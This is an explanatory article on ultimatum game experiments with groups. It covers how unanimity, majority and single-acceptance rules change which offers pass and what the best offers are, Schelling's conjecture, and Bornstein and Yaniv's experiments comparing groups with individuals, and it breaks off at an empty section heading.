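# Group ultimatum game experiments: how group decision rules change offers and the acceptance of unfair divisions

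## The ultimatum game and the ways of putting a group into it

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment with two roles. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, the pie, and a responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, both sides receive what the proposer suggested; if not, both get nothing. The responder cannot make a counter-offer. Economists and psychologists have used the game since the early 1980s to study bargaining and fairness, mostly with one person in each role.

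Outside the laboratory, groups such as families, boards of directors and legislatures often make or answer final offers, and the way a group reaches its decision may change the bargain. Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour (2011), in *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining*, trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who conjectured that a government may have a stronger position in negotiations with foreign governments if its agreements must be ratified at home. Experimenters have looked for such effects by having groups play one or both roles in the ultimatum game. Some also vary whether a group of responders needs at least one member, a majority or everyone to accept an offer.

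### The two-person game and its prediction

Game theorists use backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first, to work out what two purely self-interested players would do when the proposer can divide a pie of 100 points only in whole points.

The responder moves last. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. An offer of exactly 0 leaves them with nothing either way, so they may accept or reject it. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 point and keeps 99, or perhaps offers 0 on the chance that the responder accepts. This backward-induction prediction assumes that both players care only about their own payoff and that the proposer knows this about the responder.

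The game has many equilibria besides the predicted one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the responder's policy is to accept 40 points or more and reject anything less. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly 40, and the responder then loses nothing by the policy because there is no low offer to reject. The same reasoning applies to any other number, so, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, every possible division of the pie is the outcome of some equilibrium. Backward induction rules out nearly all of these equilibria because they rest on a threat that a self-interested responder would not carry out. If offered 39 points, such a responder would take them rather than get nothing. Güth and Kocher conclude that an equal split is not in itself much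 of a problem for game theory. Rejections of positive offers are, since a responder who turns down 20 points gives up 20 points.

### What individuals do

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first ultimatum game experiment. Armin Falk summarises the results in his lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Twenty-one proposers divided sums of 4 or 10 German marks. They offered 37 percent on average, and seven of them offered exactly half. When the same participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

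Later experiments have found a slightly higher average offer but otherwise similar results. Tisserand (2014), in *Ultimatum game*, pooled 97 observations from 42 articles and found a weighted average offer of 42.3 percent. The newest summary of the pooled data, Schank and Miller's *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026), reports a mean offer of 41.5 percent, with half the pie as the most common offer and 16 percent of offers rejected. Fewer than 4 percent of offers were for a tenth of the pie or less, although backward induction predicts that all offers would be about that low.

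Responders reject offers more often as the offers get smaller. This pattern is dependable, and *Electrophysiological correlates of why humans deviate from rational decision‐making*, a 2024 registered replication concerned mainly with brain activity, reproduced it. Accounts differ on how steeply rejections rise. In Schank and Miller's summary, rejections fall roughly along a straight line, from near certainty at an offer of zero to almost none at half the pie. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance drops quickly towards zero once offers fall below 20 percent. Rejection rates also differ between populations. In a comparison that the textbook publisher CORE Econ reports in *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 percent.

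Proposers earn less by making low offers to responders like these. If acceptance follows the straight line exactly, responders accept an offer of 50 every time, 40 four times in five, 30 three times in five, and so on down. A proposer then earns an average of 50 points by offering 50, 60 × 0.8 = 48 by offering 40, 70 × 0.6 = 42 by offering 30, and about 2 by making the supposedly rational offer of 1. Güth and Kocher reach a similar conclusion from actual rejection rates, finding that the most profitable offer is either an equal split or around 40 percent.

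The evidence is mixed on whether players simply need more practice. Offers dropped after a week in the 1982 experiment, which hints that they do. But Güth and Kocher cite a later experiment in which people played 100 rounds with changing partners and quickly converged on proposers offering, and responders demanding, an equal share. They also cite a meta-study in which experienced responders became less willing to accept low offers.

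The average offer of 40-odd percent doesn't show why proposers offer that much. A proposer may offer half because half seems right, or because anything less might be rejected. Both motives produce the same offer to a single responder. With several responders and a known voting rule, the offers can differ, because a proposer who fears rejection has a strong reason to consider how the votes are counted, while one who offers half out of fairness has none.

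### The minimum acceptable offer and the strategy method

An ordinary ultimatum game yields little information about responders. Each responder answers only one offer, and most offers are close to half, so the experimenter seldom sees how people would respond to 10 or 20 points. The strategy method avoids this problem by having responders state in advance how they would answer each possible offer. Their answer to the proposer's actual offer is binding and determines the payment, so they have a reason to answer truthfully.

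In a shorter version, responders state only their minimum acceptable offer, the smallest amount they would accept. This is enough only if a responder who accepts one amount would also accept any larger amount. Güth and Kocher find that most responders would, though a small number reject even the rare offers above half. Across published experiments, responders who decide in advance are somewhat less willing to accept than those who react to an actual offer, so results from the two procedures are not quite interchangeable.

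In Schank and Miller's summary, the average minimum acceptable offer is 27.1 percent of the pie, well below the average offer. A population playing any of the Nash equilibria described above would show no such gap, since each proposer would offer exactly the responder's minimum. Real proposers do not know the minimum of the person they face, but they can have some idea of how minimums vary from person to person, and Elbittar and colleagues build their model on this. If three responders in ten have a minimum above 30 points, an offer of 30 to a randomly drawn responder fails with probability 0.3. Doing the same for every offer size *x* gives the rejection curve, *P(x)*, the probability that one responder rejects an offer of *x*. The model sets *P* to 1 at an offer of nothing and 0 at an equal split, which fits the data reasonably well.

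### Four ways of bringing in a group

The simplest change is to replace each player with a joint-decision group, whose members talk, reach one decision and share one payoff. In *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) had three people discuss face to face what to offer and another three discuss whether to accept it. The two groups divided 100 points, and if the offer was accepted, each member received half an Israeli shekel for every point their group got. Groups offered less than individuals and accepted less. They had up to ten minutes to decide but no instructions on how to do so, so the design includes the effects of real discussion but does not control the decision rule.

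Other experimenters pair a single proposer with a committee of responders, who each give their own answer, and a fixed rule combines the answers. Messick, Moore and Bazerman (1997), in *Ultimatum Bargaining with a Group*, used a committee of five. In the general form, which modellers call the multiplayer ultimatum game, one of *N* players proposes and the other *N* − 1 respond. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, have the proposer offer a share *p* of the pie. If at least *M* responders accept, the proposer keeps 1 − *p* and each responder gets *p*/(*N* − 1), including any who voted against. If fewer than *M* accept, nobody gets anything. They ran the game online with groups of five and of ten, using the strategy method, in which every participant submitted both an offer and a minimum acceptable offer before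 the experimenters formed random groups and calculated the payments.

Elbittar and colleagues put three people on each side and allowed no discussion. The responders vote on an offer without any contact with each other and without knowing who the other two are. They are a group only because they share an outcome and a rule combines their votes. Members of the same side receive equal amounts. The design excludes discussion so that any change in offers when the rule changes is much easier to attribute to the rule. The drawback is that few real boards or families decide without talking.

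In all three of these arrangements, the people who vote are the people who get the money. Feicht, Grimm and colleagues (2015), in *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining*, used a game in which some recipients have no vote, with wage bargaining in mind. A proposer divides 100 euros between themselves and two groups of three recipients. Members of the same group must get the same amount, but one group may get more than the other. Three of the six recipients sit on a committee that accepts or rejects the whole division. They may all come from one group, or two may come from one group and one from the other. If the committee accepts, everyone gets the proposed amounts, and if it rejects, everyone gets nothing. Rejection therefore takes money from the three recipients without a vote as well as from the proposer.

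Backward induction predicts nearly the same outcome in all these designs. If every responder accepts any offer above zero, the proposer can win one vote, a majority or a unanimous vote equally easily, and so offers next to nothing. The decision rule can matter only because some responders reject positive offers.

### What counts as an equal split

Bornstein and Yaniv had two individuals divide 50 shekels, about 17 dollars at the time, and two groups of three divide 150, so an equal split gave every participant 25 shekels. If the groups had divided the same sum as the individuals, each member would have been playing for a third of the money, and any difference in behaviour might have come from the smaller stakes. Elbittar and colleagues tripled their prize for the same reason. However, participants who think about the total rather than their own share may still feel that groups are playing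 for more.

When both sides have the same number of members, splitting the pie equally between the sides also splits it equally among the people. This is not true with one proposer and several responders. If the pie is 100 points and there are four responders, an offer of 50 splits it equally between the sides but leaves the proposer with 50 and each responder with 12.5. To give all five people 20 points, the proposer has to offer 80. With nine responders, the offer has to be 90, and in general it has to be a share of (*N* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of people. Enlarging the pie does not remove the inequality. If the pie is 400 points and the proposer offers half, each of the four responders gets 50, as in an evenly split two-person game over 100 points, but the proposer gets 200.

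This means that comparing percentages can be misleading. An offer of 60 percent would be unusually generous between two people, but from one proposer to a committee of four it is less than an equal split per head. The same problem affects minimum acceptable offers. In the game of Santos and colleagues, a responder states a minimum for the offer to the whole group, so a participant in a group of five who states 40 percent is willing to accept 10 percent of the pie. In the experiment of Feicht and colleagues, an equal split gives everyone, including the proposer, about 14.29 euros, so a proposer who keeps 30 euros takes more than twice an equal share while giving away 70 percent of the money.

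### Three decision rules and their names

Researchers have given the group decision rules several names, but all of them can be described by *M*, the number of responders who must accept for an offer to pass. If *M* equals the number of responders, a single rejection blocks the offer. If *M* is 1, only a unanimous rejection blocks it. Under majority rule, more than half of the responders must accept, which means two out of three or three out of five. Santos and colleagues note that no offer can pass if *M* is above the number of responders, and that every offer passes if *M* is below 1. The second case matches the dictator game, where one player simply decides how much to give.

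| Rule | Required acceptances (*M*) | Label in Elbittar and colleagues | Label that Feicht and colleagues report from the Messick experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must accept | every responder | unanimity with rejection default | conjunctive rule |
| Majority rule | more than half | majority rule | not used |
| One acceptance is enough | 1 | unanimity with acceptance default | disjunctive rule |

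The words "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" come from the logical terms for "and" and "or". Under the conjunctive rule, every responder must find the offer acceptable, so the proposer has to meet the highest minimum acceptable offer on the committee. Under the disjunctive rule, only one responder must find it acceptable, so the proposer has to meet only the lowest minimum.

"Unanimity" appears in the names of two opposite rules, which differ in their default. With a rejection default, the offer fails unless everyone votes for it, and with an acceptance default, it passes unless everyone votes against it. When Feicht and colleagues write only "unanimity rule" about their own experiment, they mean that all three committee members must accept.

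## How a decision rule changes which offers pass

A decision rule combines several individual answers into one, so its effect on an offer depends on how often individuals reject that offer. The rejection curve *P(x)* gives the probability that one responder rejects a given offer. The curve and the decision rule together give the group's rejection probability if responders decide independently and each is as likely to reject an offer in a group as alone. Elbittar and colleagues base their predictions on both assumptions.

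### Three responders

Suppose each of three responders independently rejects an offer with probability *P*. If one acceptance is enough, the offer fails only when all three reject it, which happens with probability *P*³.

If all three must accept, the offer passes with probability (1 − *P*)³ and fails with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)³.

Under majority rule, the offer fails when two or three responders reject it. All three reject with probability *P*³. Exactly two reject with probability 3*P*²(1 − *P*), because any of the three may be the one who accepts. The offer therefore fails with probability *P*³ + 3*P*²(1 − *P*).

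If one responder in four would reject an offer, a group of three randomly chosen responders would reject it 1.6 percent of the time when rejection must be unanimous, 15.6 percent when it takes a majority, and 57.8 percent when one vote is enough. The responders' opinions are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes only from how their votes are counted.

| Chance that one responder rejects | One acceptance is enough | Majority rule | All must accept |
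|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 75% | 42.2% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

Compared with a single responder, a group always rejects less often if one acceptance is enough and more often if all must accept. Majority rule exaggerates whatever most individuals would do. An offer that fewer than half of responders would reject is safer with a majority committee than with one person, and an offer that more than half would reject is riskier. (One sentence in the published paper has this the wrong way round, but the paper's formulas agree with the table.)

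The differences between the rules depend heavily on the responders' independence. If three responders always had the same minimum acceptable offer, they would vote alike and the group would reject with probability *P* under every rule. Members of real committees often share a background or have talked beforehand, so they probably fall between this case and full independence, and the rules would then differ less than in the table.

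### Larger committees

The same reasoning works for any number of responders, *n*, and any number of required acceptances, *M*. The probability that exactly *k* of them accept is C(*n*, *k*)(1 − *P*)ᵏ*P*ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* from *M* to *n* gives the probability that the offer passes.

As a committee grows, the difference in failure rates between unanimity and majority rule widens. If each responder has a 25 percent chance of rejecting and all must accept, the offer fails 57.8 percent of the time with three responders, 76.3 percent with five and 92.5 percent with nine. Under majority rule, it fails 15.6, 10.4 and 4.9 percent of the time at the same sizes.

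If the responders are ranked from the lowest minimum acceptable offer to the highest, an offer passes if it reaches the minimum of the *M*th responder. Feicht and colleagues, who rank responders by how much they dislike inequality, call this person the critical responder. In a committee of three that votes by majority rule, the critical responder is the one in the middle.

In a small committee, the proposer doesn't know who the critical responder will be, because chance decides which people are on it. In a very large committee, chance matters much less, and the share of members who accept an offer will be close to 1 − *P(x)*, the share of the whole population who would accept it. The offer almost certainly passes if that share is above *M*/*n* and almost certainly fails if it is below. The proposer therefore needs to satisfy only the person whose minimum is higher than those of a fraction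 *M*/*n* of the population. If two-thirds must accept, that person's minimum is higher than those of two-thirds of the population. Under majority rule, that person is the median responder.

Political economists often use the median in this way. Elbittar and colleagues cite Romer and Rosenthal's work from the late 1970s, in which an official who controls what goes on the ballot in effect bargains with the median voter. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) also models take-it-or-leave-it offers to a large group of voters. There, too, a better offer is more likely to pass under every voting rule, and proposers weigh this against what they give up by offering more.

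### The proposer's best offer

A proposer who raises an offer keeps less of the pie but is more likely to have the offer accepted. The best offer is the one at which, for a small further increase, the loss from keeping less equals the gain from the higher chance of acceptance.

A proposer's expected payoff is the amount they keep multiplied by the chance of acceptance, so we can compare the loss and gain from a higher offer as proportions. A proposer who keeps 60 points loses a sixtieth of that amount, or about 1.7 percent, by offering one more point. This loss is the same under every decision rule, but the proportional increase in the chance of acceptance varies by rule, so the best offer does too.

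Suppose the extra point lowers *P* by a small amount *d*. A single responder's chance of accepting rises from 1 − *P* to 1 − *P* + *d*, a proportional gain of *d*/(1 − *P*). For a group of three, the proportional gain is this amount multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule:

| Rule | Factor | Effect on the best offer |
|---|---|---|
| All must accept | 3 | always raises it |
| Majority rule | 6*P*/(1 + 2*P*) | raises it if *P* is above one quarter, lowers it if *P* is below |
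| One acceptance is enough | 3*P*²/(1 + *P* + *P*²) | always lowers it |

If all three responders must accept, the extra point raises three chances that are multiplied together, so it is worth three times as much as with one responder. If one acceptance is enough, the point is worth less than with one responder for any *P* below 1, so a proposer who has found the best offer to a single responder can save money by offering the group less.

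The factor for majority rule equals 1 when 6*P* = 1 + 2*P*, or *P* = 1/4. A vote can change a majority decision only if the other two responders disagree, which happens with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*). When *P* is small, the other two usually both accept, so winning over the third rarely changes the outcome and the proposer does better to offer less. When *P* is larger, the other two often split, so the extra point has a good chance of winning a vote that decides the outcome.

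The best offer depends on how much an extra point helps, not on how safe the offer already is. The turning point is therefore one quarter, even though majority rule makes an offer safer whenever *P* is below one half. If *P* is 40 percent, a majority committee is less likely than a single responder to reject, but the proposer should still offer the committee more.

Elbittar and colleagues state the result as a proposition. Write *x*(one), *x*(majority) and *x*(all) for a proposer's best offers under the three rules, and *x*(single) for the best offer to one responder. Then:

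- if *P* is below one quarter at *x*(single), *x*(one) < *x*(majority) < *x*(single) < *x*(all);
- if *P* is above one quarter at *x*(single), *x*(one) < *x*(single) < *x*(majority) < *x*(all).

The proposition holds for risk-neutral proposers, who care only about the average payoff, and for risk-averse ones, who would accept a lower average for more certainty. It requires the rejection curve to be straight or to flatten out as offers rise wherever *P* is one half or less. Otherwise, several offers could each be better for the proposer than slightly higher or lower ones, and a change of rule could make the proposer jump from one to another. The usual straight-line and S-shaped curves meet this condition.

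The prediction for each of the two unanimity rules is the same for every proposer, but the prediction for majority rule depends on how much risk the proposer takes with a single responder. Someone whose offers to a single responder carry little risk of rejection should offer somewhat less to a committee that decides by majority. Someone who takes more than a one-in-four risk, perhaps because they believe an extra point does little to win responders over, should offer the committee somewhat more. A laboratory is likely to contain both kinds of proposer, so majority rule might bring individual offers closer together without changing the average much.

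### A worked example

The proposition gives the order of the best offers and not how far apart they are. For that one needs an actual rejection curve. Elbittar and colleagues estimated one from the votes in their experiment, and for a responder playing alone it is

*P(x)* = 1/(1 + exp(0.230*x* − 6.214)),

where *x* is the offer out of 100 points and exp is the exponential function. This is an S-shaped curve. It gives a rejection probability of 83 percent for an offer of 20, 50 percent for 27, 14 percent for 35 and half a percent for 50. The midpoint of 27 is very close to the average minimum acceptable offer that Schank and Miller found in the pooled data.

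The following numbers are only an illustration, because Elbittar and colleagues did not calculate the best offers from this curve. They come from putting the curve into the formulas for three responders and finding the whole-number offer with the highest average payoff. Here, an offer of 50 is an equal split per head.

| Rule | Best offer | Chance that one responder rejects it | Chance that the offer fails | Proposer's average payoff |
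|---|---|---|---|---|
| One acceptance is enough | 31 | 28.6% | 2.3% | 67.4 |
| Majority rule | 36 | 11.2% | 3.5% | 61.8 |
| Single responder | 38 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 57.4 |
| All must accept | 43 | 2.5% | 7.2% | 52.9 |

The best offer to a single responder carries a 7.4 percent risk of rejection. That is well below one quarter, so majority rule lowers the best offer, but only by two points. The best offer falls by seven points if one acceptance is enough and rises by five if all must accept.

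A proposer who offers 38 under every rule loses a different amount under each. If all must accept, an offer of 38 fails 21 percent of the time and earns 49.2 points on average, 3.7 fewer than an offer of 43. If one acceptance is enough, the offer is almost certain to pass, but the proposer loses 5.4 points by offering more than necessary. Under majority rule, the loss is 0.7 points. Proposers who learn from their earnings would have little reason to notice the difference between a majority committee and a single responder, and an experiment would need a lot of data to detect it.

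The responders do better when all must accept. Each receives 39.9 points on average, counting failed offers as zero, compared with 35.2 for a single responder. The rule doesn't make agreement less likely in this example, because the proposer raises the offer enough to make up for the extra chances of rejection.

With nine responders, the gaps are wider. The best offer is 25 if one acceptance is enough, 33 under majority rule and 47 if all must accept. In a very large committee, the proposer needs to offer only slightly more than 27, the median on this curve, under majority rule, or about 30 if two-thirds must accept. A single responder gets 38 because the proposer has to guard against meeting an unusually demanding person, and a large committee deciding by majority removes that risk.

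These numbers leave out two features of the published model. It allows some people to be more inclined to reject than others, while the curve describes only a person in the middle. Averaging over everyone would give a flatter curve, with more rejections of fairly generous offers. In the model, responders also become less likely to reject a given offer from round to round. By the tenth round, this is equivalent to adding about 3.4 points to every offer, so the curve shifts left and proposers could offer less.

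The best offers also depend on the shape of the curve. With the straight line from the previous section, which runs from certain rejection at 0 to certain acceptance at 50, the best offer is 27 if one acceptance is enough, 42 under majority rule and 50 if all must accept. The best offer to a single responder is also 50, so majority rule now lowers it by eight points. Requiring everyone to accept doesn't raise the best offer, because a single responder already gets an equal split.

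### Self-interested voters and votes that cannot change the result

Backward induction predicts the same tiny offer under every rule, because *P* is zero for any positive offer to self-interested responders. This prediction needs an extra assumption when a committee responds. In the two-person game, rejecting a positive offer always costs the responder money, but a committee member may be unable to affect the result. Suppose three responders vote by majority rule on an offer of 80 points, and each expects the other two to reject it. One vote to accept won't save the offer, so no responder gains by switching. Rejection by all three is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although each would be 80 points better off if the offer passed. It is also an equilibrium if all must accept for the offer to pass.

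Backward induction rules out a threat to reject 39 points in the two-person game, but not in a committee that needs more than one vote to accept. If all the members expect each other to reject 39, none of them loses anything by rejecting it too. Three self-interested responders could therefore, in principle, hold out for 40 points, or for 60. They could not if one acceptance were enough, because any one of them could then get the money by accepting.

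In an earlier version of their paper, Elbittar and colleagues deal with this problem by assuming that responders vote sincerely, meaning that they vote for the outcome they prefer. For a responder who would rather have 80 points than nothing, voting to reject is "weakly dominated", which means that it is never better than voting to accept and is worse when the other two responders are split. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the same argument for sincere voting works for every responder, including one who would rather have nothing than an insulting offer. The researchers also designed their experiment with the problem in mind. They had responders vote on the offer in front of them, because voting on minimum acceptable offers stated in advance might have produced several equilibria that would be hard to tell apart in the data.

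The argument fails if people value the vote itself. Elbittar and colleagues consider a responder who gets some satisfaction from voting against a low offer even when the vote has no effect. A responder playing alone gives up the whole offer, say 30 points, by rejecting it. In a group, voting against the offer costs 30 points only if the vote is decisive. If each of the other two responders rejects with probability 25 percent, the average cost is 16.9 points when all must accept, 11.3 under majority rule and 1.9 when one acceptance is enough. People who enjoy protesting should therefore vote against offers more often in groups than alone, and most often when their votes are least likely to be decisive. *P* would then change with the rule, and the formulas above, which use the same *P* throughout, would be wrong. Elbittar and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether *P* changes.

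The formulas also assume that a rejection ends the game. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) analyse a two-round game in which a "no" vote in the first round signals that a responder will be harder to satisfy. Under unanimity, this helps the responder, who gets a better offer in the second round. Under majority rule, it generally hurts the responder, because the proposer can leave them out and buy the votes of others. A proposer who has to pay every responder the same amount, as in the experiment of Elbittar and colleagues, cannot leave anyone out.

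### Schelling's conjecture

In the worked example, responders gain from a rule that makes them harder to satisfy. Long before these experiments, Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but makes a binding bet with a third party. The buyer will forfeit 5,000 dollars if the buyer pays more than 16,000. A seller who knows about the bet knows that the buyer will walk away from a higher price.

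Schelling applied the same reasoning to governments. If American negotiators are free to make any deal, foreign governments may expect them to give way rather than let the talks fail. If a law limits what the negotiators can agree to, and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it, the other side can see that their position is firm. Schelling also recognized that a side that limits itself too tightly may demand more than the other side can concede, and both may then end up with nothing.

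Political scientists now use the name "Schelling conjecture" for the claim that such constraints help a negotiator, according to Humphreys in *Strategic Ratification*. Humphreys traces much of the later work to Robert Putnam, who in 1988 described the constraint as a "win-set", the set of agreements that a negotiator's supporters at home prefer to no change. A smaller win-set rules out some deals that are bad for the negotiator but can also rule out good ones. In the ultimatum game, the offers that pass correspond to the win-set. Requiring every responder to accept shrinks this set, which raises the best offer in the worked example from 38 to 43 but also makes an offer of 38 fail a fifth of the time.

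Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, show theoretically that a group can get a larger share by requiring more than a simple majority to ratify an agreement made by its representative, but a minority may then block an agreement that would have benefited the group. In another theoretical paper, *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) find that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires but does not depend on how many members it has. The University of Utah's article about their work, *rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, gives the example of a treaty between the United States and Mexico that needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators of the time. This made it harder for Mexico to play the states off against each other than a lower requirement would have.

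The conjecture does not hold in every model. In *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, Tarar (2001) finds that when both sides face constraints at home, a tightly constrained negotiator does better against one with a loose or moderate constraint. But if the two sides are uncertain about each other, the opposite can happen, and delay can leave both worse off than if neither had been constrained. The ultimatum game has some of this uncertainty, because the proposer doesn't know the responders' minimums, but it doesn't allow delay.

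Humphreys makes a more basic objection to models in which the people who ratify an agreement act as if they face a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In such models, ratification makes no difference if the ratifiers prefer every possible deal to no deal, just as the decision rule makes no difference to self-interested responders in the ultimatum game. But a parliament that rejects a treaty can often send the negotiators back for a better one. In Humphreys's model, where bargaining continues after a rejection, a ratification requirement helps the negotiator even though the ratifier would rather have any deal than none, except when the negotiators are very impatient and the thing they are bargaining over is hard to divide. An ultimatum experiment may therefore understate the effect of a ratification requirement, because responders cannot hold out for a better offer.

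Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied a real negotiation, a conference of European Union governments, and found that a hawkish parliament at home could give a national negotiating team power, perhaps more than making the first proposal did. Countries with a hawkish parliament and moderate divisions at home tended to do best, while highly divided governments did poorly. Such evidence can't easily separate the effect of a ratification rule from that of the opinions of those who vote under it, because a country usually has only one rule and one parliament at a time.

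A lab experiment can change the decision rule while keeping opinions roughly constant. Elbittar and colleagues point out that Schelling's argument, applied to voting rules, relies on two assumptions that such an experiment can test. The first is that a rule only adds up individual decisions without changing them. The second is that the people on the other side understand how the rule affects their chances.

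## Experiments in which groups discuss and decide together

The formulas for voting committees leave out discussion, which may change what members want, how well they understand the game, or what they expect the other side to accept. A rejection curve estimated from people who answered alone can't show these effects, so experimenters have had groups discuss and play the game, and compared them with individuals.

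### Two experiments with groups of three

Bornstein and Yaniv, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made this comparison in two experiments, each with 80 male students. In each experiment, 20 students played as individuals in ten pairs, and the other 60 formed 20 groups of three, which also played in ten pairs. Bornstein and Yaniv recruited only men because the samples were small and earlier work had found differences between men and women in the ultimatum game.

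In the first experiment, proposers wrote down how they wanted to divide 100 points. The experimenters took each offer to a responder in another room, who accepted or rejected it in writing. The groups followed the same procedure, but each had its own room, up to ten minutes to talk and three times as much to divide. Participants left one at a time and did not find out whom they had played against.

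The second experiment also hid the choices from the experimenter who dealt with the participants. Earlier research on the dictator game had found that people gave much less when their choices were hidden this way, so some of the generosity in ordinary experiments may come from a wish to look good. Proposers received 50 shekels in paper coupons and sealed the other side's share in an envelope. A cashier outside the laboratory, who had no other contact with the participants, exchanged the coupons for money.

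The table lists the percentage of the pie that each proposer asked to keep.

| Experiment | Proposers | Percentage kept in each of the ten proposals | Average | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Individuals | 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 60, 64 | 51.4 | none |
| First | Groups | 50, 50, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 73, 75 | 60.8 | one of the 60s |
| Second | Individuals | 46, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 60, 60, 68, 80 | 56.4 | the 80 |
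| Second | Groups | 50, 50, 60, 60, 60, 70, 76, 80, 80, 80 | 66.6 | none |

Groups asked for about ten points more than individuals in each experiment. Across both experiments, 60 percent of individuals but only 30 percent of groups proposed an equal split. Nine of the 20 groups tried to keep 70 percent or more, compared with one of the 20 individuals. When the experimenter couldn't see their choices, individuals offered 5 points less and groups 5.8 points less, but this change was not statistically significant.

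Bornstein and Yaniv's evidence that groups offer less is fairly good for such a small study. The second experiment is less certain by itself, because they used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a probability of about 6 percent that chance alone would produce so large a gap, just above the usual 5 percent limit. When they analyzed both experiments together, the probability was below 1 percent.

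Proposers gained from being in a group, and responders lost about as much. Across both experiments, counting rejected offers as zero, individual proposers earned an average of 49.9 points and individual responders 45.1. Proposing groups earned 60.7 points and responding groups 34.3. Proposers and responders together earned 95 points in both cases because 19 out of 20 offers were accepted.

### Three hypotheses

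Bornstein and Yaniv considered three reasons why groups might behave differently from individuals.

Groups may be more competitive than individuals. Social psychologists had found this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. A competitive group would offer less and be less willing to accept an unfair offer. Kim, Kim and Han explain in *I CAN stand this, but WE CAN'T* that competitiveness and self-interest have opposite effects on a responder. Accepting an unfair offer brings in some money but leaves the other side with more, so a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept, while one who wants to do better than the other side should reject it.

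Groups may instead be more rational, in the narrow sense of playing closer to the backward-induction prediction. Some economists had argued that people who are new to the game choose an equal split because it is the obvious solution, and abandon it once they understand the strategic position. Discussion might speed up that understanding. Groups do much better than individuals at problems where the right answer is easy to recognise once someone has said it. If the argument that "something is better than nothing" is as easy to recognise as right, one member who thinks of it could persuade the others. Groups would then make smaller offers than individuals and accept smaller ones.

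The third possibility is that groups have a better idea of the social norm. If everyone has a rough idea of a reasonable offer, the members of a group might average theirs. The average of three independent estimates has the same expected value as one estimate but a third of the variance. Groups would therefore offer the same amount as individuals on average, but their offers would vary less. Responders' ideas would also vary less, so proposers and responders would disagree less often about what is reasonable.

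| Hypothesis | Offers by groups | Rejections by groups |
|---|---|---|
| More competitive | lower | more frequent |
| More rational | lower | as frequent or less |
| Better informed about the norm | the same on average, with less variation | less frequent |

The results do not fit the norm hypothesis. Groups offered less than individuals, and their proposals varied more. The standard deviation of the percentages kept was 10.5 for groups and 6.5 for individuals in the first experiment, and 12.1 and 10.7 in the second. Averaging three independent estimates should have reduced the individual standard deviations to about 3.7 and 6.2. Bornstein and Yaniv mention that bargaining between groups may have a separate, less generous norm. This could explain the lower offers, but it would explain the wider spread only if people also disagree more about that norm.

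The other two hypotheses both predict lower offers, so choosing between them depends on the rejection rates. Responding groups and individual responders both rejected one offer in 20, although the groups received lower offers. Bornstein and Yaniv concluded that groups are willing to accept less than individuals, and are therefore more rational rather than more competitive.

### Whether groups accept less

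This conclusion rests on very few observations. Four proposers tried to keep 80 percent of the pie. Three were groups, and the groups they faced accepted. The fourth was an individual, whose offer was rejected by the individual responder. If groups and individuals were equally likely to reject 20 percent, a single rejection among these four offers would still have come from the individual one time in four. Bornstein and Yaniv acknowledge that they have too few observations for a definite conclusion. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) are similarly careful in their review of experiments with groups, *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, writing that the groups "possibly accepted" smaller proposals.

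Responding groups accepted all nine offers of 30 percent or less. Based on the linear relationship between offer size and rejection that Schank and Miller found in the pooled data, the chance that nine individuals would all accept those same offers is about 1 in 560. But the pooled data come from many countries, and Bornstein and Yaniv cite a four-country comparison in which Israelis made lower offers than Americans and were willing to accept less. Individual students in Jerusalem might have accepted most of these offers too, but only one of them received an offer of 30 percent or less, so we can't tell from these experiments.

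The data also do not rule out that groups are more competitive. Groups rejected one offer in 20, which is compatible with a true rejection rate between almost zero and about 25 percent. The rejected offer was a fairly generous 40 percent, whereas individual responders accepted all five offers they received between 32 and 40 percent.

The strategy method would have produced much better evidence. If each responding group had discussed every possible offer or agreed on a minimum acceptable offer, ten groups would have given ten usable answers about an offer of 20 percent.

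Two individuals and no groups offered more than half the pie, which Bornstein and Yaniv take as further support for the idea that groups understand the game better. With 20 individuals and 20 groups, both cases would be individuals by chance about one time in four. These two offers have little effect on the main result. If both proposers had offered an equal split, the gap between groups and individuals would still be 8.4 points in the first experiment and 9.8 in the second.

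"More rational" also needs some qualification. Every proposer, group or individual, offered at least 20 percent, and the groups' average offers were 39.2 and 33.4 percent, far above the minimum. Offering 20 percent isn't obviously smart either, since Güth and Kocher found that the most profitable offer to an individual is at least about 40 percent. A group that offers 20 percent may understand the game well and expect an unusually accommodating opponent, or it may be taking a risk out of greed.

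### What proposers expect of a group

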